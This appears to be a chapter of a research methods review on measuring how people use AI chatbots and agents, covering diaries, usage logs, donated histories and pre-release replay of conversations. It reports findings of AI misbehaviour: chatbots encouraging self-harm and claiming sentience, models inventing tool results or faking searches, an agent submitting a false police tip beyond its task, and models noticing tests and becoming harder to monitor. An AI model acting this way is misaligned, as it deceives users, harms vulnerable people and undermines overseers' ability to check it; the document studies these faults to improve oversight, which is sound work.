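### What a provider's logs leave out

Provider logs contain far more conversations than any diary, but users seldom type their reasons for using an AI into the chat. The diary form in the emotional-support study asked participants why they had gone to an AI in that situation. Across diaries and interviews, all 24 participants mentioned convenience, and 17 felt safer from judgment or gossip than they would with another person.

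Diaries can also record what happens after a chat. One participant tried a method the AI had suggested for talking to their partner and reported that things improved. Another wrote in their second entry that the AI's replies had left them feeling unseen, and doubted the instructions they had given it. They changed the instructions and reported feeling more understood in the next entry. A chat log would contain the new instructions but probably not the disappointment that led to them.

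Many people divide a task between competing products, and each company sees only its own part. A participant in the study by Pyo and colleagues developed ideas for an application essay with ChatGPT, then moved the text to Claude to polish it. In OpenAI's records, this user might seem to have abandoned the essay. Another participant used Gemini to look for evidence for ChatGPT's claims, then asked ChatGPT whether the evidence was sound.

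People also stop using an AI for different reasons, and a company that sees only gaps in use can't tell a user who has recovered from one who is dissatisfied. In interviews by Chen and Hiniker, one person no longer needed the AI after exams, another had recovered from a breakup with a human partner, and a third missed doing things together in person. Seven of the 16 participants had broken up with their AI at some point, and five of those had returned.

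### Striking events and the apparent rate

If people write diary entries mainly after striking events, those events will look more common than they are. Suppose someone has 40 chats in two weeks and four go badly, a true rate of 10%. If they write about all four bad chats but only six of the 36 ordinary ones, 40% of the diary's ten entries will describe a bad chat.

In general, let p be the true rate, a the chance that a striking event leads to an entry, and b the chance that an ordinary one does:

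apparent rate = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is 0.1, a is 1 and b is 1/6, which gives 0.4. The bias comes from the difference between a and b. If they were equal, the diary would show the right rate on average, even if the person skipped most chats.

A fixed daily prompt can correct this. Each evening, the person reports how many chats they had that day and how many went badly. The answers add up to 40 and four, so the rate is again 10%. The form needs both numbers because a yes-or-no question about whether anything went badly would measure the share of days with a bad chat instead. If the four bad chats fell on different days, that share would be four days out of 14, or 29%.

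The correction also depends on people filling in the form on bad days. If the person had three chats on each of two bad days and skipped the form both days, two of the 34 chats in the remaining entries would be bad, or 6%.

Some researchers ask for striking events because they want variety. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, asked 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for three experiences they found "interesting or noteworthy". This is a sensible way to prepare for an interview, but it cannot show how often such experiences occur. Similarly, in the emotional-support study, 22 of 24 people reported moving from difficult to positive feelings in at least one chat, but most of their chats may have had no such effect.

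### A diary with random assignment

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) added a diary to a randomized experiment. They assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search. The Google group added a term to each query to turn off AI summaries, and the researchers used screenshots to check this. Participants spent at least 10 minutes a day on the topic and at least 20 minutes writing about how they had looked for information. They took a short knowledge test at the start and a longer one at the end.

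AI-written entries would defeat the purpose of the diary, so the researchers told participants not to use AI for writing and disabled copying and pasting in the form. They also read the entries every day, gave feedback, and removed people who repeatedly submitted poor ones. These checks make cheating less convenient, but a participant could still retype an AI's answer, and even a careful reader may not detect it.

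The ChatGPT group scored 11.62 on the final test and the Google group 12.86, a difference of d = 0.55. The reported p-value of 0.069 corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that ChatGPT helps, would give about 0.14. Only 14 of 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of 40 in the Google group finished. With so few participants, the study had 80% power only to detect effects of about d = 0.97 or more. The attrition also weakens the comparison between the groups. The paper's conclusion that ChatGPT users learned less is plausible, but the test scores alone don't establish it.

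The diaries suggest how the tools may have affected learning. ChatGPT users started with a narrow question in 32 of 98 entries, compared with 5 of 140 for Google users. ChatGPT users described checking information against another source in 3 entries, and Google users did so in 27. When tested at the start, about the same share of each group could interpret a nutrition label (64% and 62%), but by the end, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group could. The diaries help explain this gap, because some ChatGPT users had written that they lacked examples of real labels.

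This comparison was one of several in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs replication. Entries by the same person are also not independent, and one participant wrote two of the ChatGPT group's three reports of checking another source. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have recorded everything they did, and they do not claim that these habits caused the lower scores.

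### Who takes part, what they remember and how writing changes them

People who volunteer for diary studies are unusually willing to examine their own behavior. In the study on emotional support, 178 people expressed interest, 61 were eligible and 24 finished. The researchers excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so the results may not apply to some of the people for whom an AI's advice matters most. Pyo and colleagues studied ten people in their twenties, most of them technically skilled.

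The way a study selects participants can also produce a finding. Beacock and colleagues report that AI errors did little to change use among people who felt that AI had made them more capable. One woman kept using a chatbot that had said it would make her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. But the study recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up AI after such a failure, so it can't show how often errors lead people to stop using AI.

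Same-day entries reduce memory errors but don't remove them. By evening, a person may have forgotten a dull morning chat or see it differently because of how the day ended. The problem is greater in a retrospective diary, where someone who now regrets a relationship may choose different screenshots from someone still in one.

Finally, regular questions can change the behavior under study. Participants in the emotional support study reported on a form after each chat what had influenced their trust, which may have made them think about trust more than they otherwise would. The participant who rewrote their instructions between two entries might have done so anyway, or might have noticed the problem only while writing. In the week-long companion trial, loneliness fell even among people who only answered daily questions. In the learning experiment, participants spent about twice as long writing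 as they were required to spend learning. The writing may have helped both groups remember the material, or prompted some ChatGPT users to check answers they would normally have accepted.

Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some participants to keep a diary and others to complete only the first and last surveys. If the two groups' answers or usage records differed at the end, the diary would be the likely cause.

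## Usage records from deployed systems

Software saves usage records automatically as people talk to an AI system. This avoids two problems with diaries, which take effort to keep and can change the behavior they record. Usage records can cover millions of people and go back years. However, they contain only what passed between the user and one product, and many published analyses count conversations without tracking individual users over time.

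### From a log to a finding

Each step from a log to a finding can introduce errors. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, for "disempowerment potential". This is where the AI may distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions.

The researchers drew conversations at random from the week of 12 to 19 December 2025. The sample represents use of that product during that week, but not use in other seasons or of other chatbots, which attract different users.

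Researchers protect users' identities. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT histories, replaced names and places with generic labels. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a system in which language models read the transcripts and researchers see totals and summaries of many similar conversations.

A grader then labels each conversation. Here a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated conditions that might add to the risk, such as a personal crisis or a strong attachment to the AI.

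The researchers checked the labels against human ratings, and more than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The small screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the reported rates probably undercount them.

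Labeling errors matter most for rare events. The grader found severe reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

Finally, to group similar cases, a model described each flagged conversation, an algorithm clustered the descriptions, and a model summarized each cluster. In one cluster, users asked for ready-made romantic messages over dozens of exchanges and appeared to send them word for word. The summaries did not always match the transcripts, so even a vivid one needs checking. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

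### Counting conversations or following people

Analyses also often don't link a person's sessions over time. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion. These could come from 76,000 people or from a much smaller number who keep coming back.

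Examining conversations one at a time also misses most consequences. In 0.048% of conversations, the grader found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending an AI-written message they later regretted. The grader could detect this only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so the researchers consider these rates a lower bound.

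A large dataset can still contain too few sessions per person to follow individuals. For example, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions per person.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They used account logins and cookies to link each user's conversations across sessions under an anonymous code. To catch people near the start of their use, they excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the same pool to see how use changed overall.

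Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from newcomers, who used the chatbot differently from the beginning. Individual users changed little: their messages became 6–10% more complex, judged by sentence length, while the corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large. Daily totals alone would have made it look as if individual users were learning new habits.

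Some of the labels in this study are unreliable. When two people judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, they agreed in only 62% of cases. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The grader agreed with one of them in 52% of cases and with the other in 39%.

### How an average can rise when nobody changes

People who leave can shift an average just as newcomers can. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot equally often. For half of them, 1% of conversations go badly, and for the other half 3% do, so the overall rate is 2%. Over the next few months, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second stop using it. That leaves 100 people with a 1% rate and 400 with a 3% rate:

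(100 × 1% + 400 × 3%) / 500 = 2.6%

The problem rate has risen by 30%, although nobody's conversations got worse.

Following a fixed group reveals the mistake. The 500 people who stayed already had an average rate of 2.6% at the start, so their own rate hasn't changed. If nobody new joins:

change in the average = change among those who stayed + (their starting rate − everyone's starting rate)

In the example, this is 0 + 0.6 percentage points.

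The overall share of bad conversations can mislead even when no users leave, because it depends on how often each person chats. If half the users have a 1% rate of bad conversations, the other half have a 3% rate, and everyone chats equally often, the overall share is 2%. If the second group starts chatting twice as often, the share rises to 2.3%, even though neither group's rate has changed. Averaging the users' individual rates with equal weight removes this effect.

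However, records from a fixed group cover people only while they keep using the system. If a chatbot harms some users so badly that they quit, the logs don't include any problems they have afterward. Researchers can at least compare the last weeks of use by people who quit with the same weeks of use by people who stayed.

### Experience with coding agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve each action but let them turn on automatic approval. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and the share was above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic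 attributes the shift mainly to growing trust, as people stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Only about five months passed between the sign-up date and publication, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. If such heavy users preferred automatic approval from the start, the share would rise with experience even if no individual changed. Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar pattern in Copilot, where heavy users already differed from light users in their earliest conversations. Anthropic could test whether individuals changed by comparing the same users' first 50 sessions with their latest 50.

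Trust is also only one reason to turn on automatic approval. Anthropic notes that some users may just be setting up the product to suit their preferences. In a later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Someone who approves nearly everything by hand loses little real oversight by automating approval. With that announcement, the company also made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans. Many users never change the default, so approval rates from before and after the switch are not comparable.

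### Donated conversations

Data donation lets researchers follow individual users without relying on a provider to run the study. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories and share them for $5. EU data protection law gives people a right to such copies. The histories contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and participants had been active for 714 days on average. Most conversations took place before the participants had heard of the study, so it could not have influenced them.

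GPT-4o labeled the role the user gave ChatGPT in each turn. The share of participants who treated it as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. But this share also rises when people chat more. If 5% of someone's conversations involve companionship, the chance of at least one in a month is 40% with ten conversations and 64% with twenty. The average share of companion turns avoids this problem, and it grew from 5.7% to 9.1%. Even this smaller rise is uncertain, because GPT-4o's role labels were only 72% accurate in a check on 50 conversations.

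The histories also help separate changes in the AI from changes in its users. From mid-2024 to the end of the data, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as expressions of feeling, rose from about 30% to about 60%, while signs that users treated it as human stayed at 20–30%. Both measures are crude because they count a user's "you" and "please" and the AI's "I", but the contrast suggests the model changed more than its users did.

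People who donate their chat histories are a selected group. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which ruled out people who had tried ChatGPT and given up. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants donated their histories, and 425 of those donors, or 15% of the original participants, took part in a follow-up.

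*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that participants were more likely to donate their chat records if they were single, had used the service longer or disclosed more about themselves. Those with higher wellbeing or more intensive use were less likely to donate. The researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and corrects the results for it. The accuracy of this correction depends on how good the information is about why people refuse.

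### Records of people who came to harm

A random sample contains few of the most serious cases, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from chatbots, many of them reached through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The team developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, and used a Gemini 3 model to apply them to every message.

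The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

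On a test set of 560 messages, the grader agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Agreement varied greatly between labels. For the label that marks a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance, so the finding that such messages also precede longer conversations deserves little weight. Two researchers read every message that the grader had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Without this check, the count of violent messages would have been 62% too high.

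Everyone in the study had shown signs of delusion, so there is no comparison group. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people may become romantic in conversations that were already going to be long. The logs often omit part of a person's history, possibly including how the trouble began.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied. The paper proposes comparing how well two statistical models fit the logs, one in which user and chatbot influence each other and one in which influence runs in only one direction. This is better than counting how often delusional messages occur together, but an unrecorded event, such as a week without sleep, could still make one side appear to influence the other.

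### Model updates as natural experiments

Researchers can treat a model update as a natural experiment by comparing the same people's conversations shortly before and after it. People's habits and circumstances change little in a few days, so a sudden change in the conversations probably comes from the new model. The comparison works only if the provider changed nothing else that day, such as memory or default settings, and if the same grader labels both periods.

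A gradual release allows a better comparison. Suppose the share of flagged conversations rises from 2.0% to 2.6% among users who have the update, and from 2.0% to 2.2% among those still waiting for it. Outside events probably explain the 0.2-point rise common to both groups, and the update explains the remaining 0.4 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. That assumption is doubtful if paying customers get the update first. If the provider instead chooses the first users at random, the release becomes a randomized trial.

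Sharma and colleagues tracked trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps longer than other conversations. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May can't alone explain the rise, because it took several months. Conversations also shifted towards riskier topics, but the rates rose within those topics too.

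The people who give ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer failures to complain about, so emotional conversations can make up a larger share of ratings even if they are no more common overall. The researchers don't attribute the trend to any single cause. Following the same users across the release would have ruled out some of these explanations.

Karnam and colleagues linked a change in users' behavior to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11% of conversations before the release, and this share rose to almost 50% afterwards. The new model probably contributed by making more suggestions. But the comparison covers many months, during which users gained experience and OpenAI added voice features. Longer conversations also give people more chances to follow at least one suggestion. Comparing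 the same users in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the release would be more convincing.

### Privacy and control of access

Linking a user's records over time makes it easier to study change, but it also increases the risk to privacy. A year of conversations can reveal a person's job, town and illness, even though one question about a symptom may not identify them. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, 35% of conversations contained personal data, often about friends and family, who had never agreed to take part.

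Researchers can limit the exposure. Hicke and Tomlinson published only figures that combined data from more than 200 users. Karnam and colleagues did not collect account profiles and plan to delete the histories within three years of finishing the research. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants revise their permission during a study. This suits long studies because participants can't know when they agree what they will confide to a chatbot months later.

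Providers decide who can examine their usage records. Hicke and Tomlinson worked with Copilot data at Microsoft, which cannot release it. Sharma and colleagues, whose team included Anthropic staff, published their grading instructions, so other companies can repeat the analysis on their own chatbots, but outsiders can't check the original result. Companies can also open their records to joint projects, as OpenAI did for a study that combined ChatGPT logs with surveys and a trial.

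WildChat, a public collection of logs from a free chatbot, is easier to obtain but less representative. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and many of its prompts look automated. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled IP address, which may change over time or be shared by several people. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymized reports of harm, including borderline cases. These reports would help researchers find early warning signs, but companies would still decide what counts as a case unless someone else set the rules.

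### Detection delay

Complete records are of little use until someone looks for the problem. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

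The model was working for Anthropic, so customer privacy doesn't explain the delay. Random checks would probably have missed the tip too, since reviewers who read 1% of sessions have a 99% chance of missing any single event. A rule that flags every form submitted to a government website would be much faster, but someone has to anticipate the danger to write it.

Gradual changes take time to detect for a statistical reason. For 80% power to detect a rise in the problem rate from p₁ to p₂, a provider needs about this many graded conversations from before the change, and as many from after it:

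n ≈ 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% requires about 14,000 graded conversations from after the change. Collecting them would take two weeks for a provider that grades 1,000 conversations a day and less than two days for one that grades 10,000. This estimate assumes that conversations are independent, so the real number is higher if many come from the same people.

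User ratings are a poor substitute for this monitoring. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief also tended to rate the conversation well, while those who regretted acting on the AI's advice rated it badly. A provider that waits for complaints will hear mostly about harms that users have recognized. Providers can also look for problems before release by using old logs to forecast how a new model will behave.

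## Replaying recorded conversations with a new model

A provider preparing to release a model can replay conversations that people had with the previous one. The requests come from real people with real purposes, which testers find hard to invent, and the provider can find faults before customers encounter them. However, the people in the recordings were responding to the previous model's replies, which may differ from the new model's.

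### The five steps of Deployment Simulation

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations cover four successive reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

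1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep everything up to and including each one.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in software that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a grader's instructions for each kind of fault and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for the released model.
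5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the actual rates with the forecasts.

The team tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as help with violent crime or replies that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to work in the background. Graders labeled only the last reply of each conversation. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply to the remaining traffic.

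The fifth step sets the method apart from most safety tests. A forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong, whereas events can hardly contradict a score on a set of difficult prompts, because that score is little guide to how often something will go wrong in real use.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of between 6.7 and 15 times in 100,000.

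Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual method, which uses prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the usual prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times. Replay therefore did better only on large changes, which matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

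For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared replay with a simpler method, which assumed that every fault would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows some of replay's best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
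|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast from replayed conversations was that the rate of this behavior would fall steeply, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

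Williams and colleagues point out that replay was more accurate than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a provider can't identify those faults before release, because it has only the forecast. Going by the published rates, replay forecast a change of at least that size from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for eight faults, and it came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption for only four of them.

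The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the results, because it had made the simulation more realistic. After seeing the results, it corrected an error that had made the usual prompts look less accurate. The p-value for replay estimating rates better than those prompts was 0.13 for the first forecasts, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the correction. Only the first set existed in time to inform the release, and it did not clearly beat the prompts. The researchers disclose all three results and do not treat the last as confirmation.

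Replay's one clear success in finding a new fault was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before that release. However, the researchers ran the audit afterwards, and the fault was fairly common and already known to them, so they regard the result as limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

### Separating two sources of error

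A forecast can fail because the test software differs from the live product, or because people say different things to the new model than they said to the old one. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Let R(old) be GPT-5.4's fault rate when it continues conversations from GPT-5.2, R(new) its rate when it continues conversations from GPT-5.4, and A the actual rate in use. Then:

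R(old) / A = [R(old) / R(new)] × [R(new) / A]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, because the model and the software are the same in both rates. The second measures the effect of the software, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same. If the older conversations multiply the rate by 1.5 and the software halves it, the forecast is 0.75 times the actual rate, and two large errors mostly cancel out.

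Most of the largest errors came from the software. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the system that generated the test replies and the one that serves customers, and they have since removed that difference. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will say.

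The researchers also found that fault rates varied considerably while the same model was in use, and for the typical fault this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not have caused the variation. Even so, anyone comparing one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

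### Simulated tools for coding agents

Conversations with coding agents are especially hard to replay. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers, and those files and computers have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model write what each tool would have returned. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees using a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. This simulator could consult the original recording, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. When a command needed nothing outside the copied code, the simulator could run it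 there and return the real output.

To measure realism, the team showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same conversation and asked which was real. This judge mistook the simulation for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the extra resources and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger or more specialized judge might still notice differences. The original recording also helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, and the two have more time to diverge over a long task.

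### A version for outsiders

Outside auditors don't have access to a provider's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and compared the resulting fault rates for five OpenAI models with the rates in actual use.

Old public conversations were a rough but usable substitute for recent private ones. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts of fault rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with public conversations from WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault in 63.9% of cases, against 50% by chance. Individual forecasts could be much less accurate. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% fell within a factor of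 about 11 of the actual rate.

Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error for dishonesty and similar faults from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty.

The forecasts were least accurate for faults connected with tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as for other faults. This is unsurprising, since about 67% of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages. For the same reason, WildChat is a poor basis for forecasting behavior in long conversations, let alone over months of use.

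Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of those models also appear in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging multi-turn conversations that tempt a model into serious misconduct. Both rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of shared models in the same order. This may be because faults in everyday chats reflect a general tendency that also governs serious cases. Or the Petri scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as invented facts, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behavior. The researchers do not know which explanation is right.

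### Faults too rare to appear

Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of conversations and a replay of n conversations finds no case of it. If the conversations are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The highest rate that would still produce an empty sample 5% of the time follows from:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a behavior never appears in n replayed conversations, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 100,000 replays, the bound is 0.003%, or about one conversation in 33,000. For a million replays, it is three per million, which would still be 300 cases a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

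OpenAI says its experiments are limited to failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, but there is a 37% chance that it would not appear at all. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying one million has a 90% chance of missing it. Replaying 30 million would give a 95% chance of catching it.

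The rule also assumes that the grader recognizes every case. If it recognizes only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Faults that nobody has described are even harder to search for. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of fault only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They also allowed for up to ten such kinds. Under these assumptions, finding none supports an upper limit of 0.0029%, about seven times the 0.0004% that the rule of three gives for a known fault and a perfect grader.

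For effects that build up over time, the relevant sample size is the number of long histories. If, as an invented example, 1% of 200,000 replayed conversations follow months of regular use, only 2,000 replays can reveal faults that appear at that stage. Finding no such faults would put the upper bound on their rate at 0.15%, or about one in 670.

To find rarer faults, researchers can oversample risky conversations and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. This works only if they know which conversations are risky. Williams and colleagues add that a fault that depends on a new ability may have no chance to appear in old conversations, so they want providers to keep using tests designed to provoke dangerous behavior.

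### Whether the model recognizes a test

Because the user's messages are real, replay should reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as ordinary use or a test. It labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests. The real conversations it mislabeled mostly came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

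Models that can spot a test when asked don't necessarily think about one unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a mention that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests that tempt models to scheme against their overseers.

In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier chats. Before a real release, the new model would instead continue chats in which an older model had written the previous replies. The difference in style might make the new model suspicious, and this comparison could not detect that.

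Some newer models very often consider whether they are being tested, at least in staged settings. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes its tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or how often it would consider the question in replayed conversations.

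A count of suspicious thoughts also doesn't show what difference they make. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of the same model. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Researchers could use replay to find out, by adding an obvious sign of a test to a random half of the replayed conversations and comparing the fault rates.

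The graders detect many kinds of dishonesty by reading the model's reasoning. If a model stops writing down its intentions, the same grader may report fewer faults even though the model's conduct has not improved. Replay does not solve this problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misconduct are weakening.

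### Questioning a copy of a long session

Replay can also start from one very long session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from 29 volunteers, mostly of programming with the agents Claude Code and Codex. They copied the text of a session up to a chosen point, gave the copy to a model, asked it an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy. The original session stayed unchanged, so no question could influence the answers to later ones.

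The main comparison covers 23 models from ten organizations at 12 points in a single session. That session has 1,242 turns, or 9,643 steps counting every message separately, including those with tool use. Two other sessions, of 3,746 and 4,918 steps, served as checks. The questions included "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and whether the model ever tires of helping with bugs. A grader scored the answers from 0, for a plain personal commitment to Python, to 3, for a typical assistant answer, such as saying that the model has no personal preferences.

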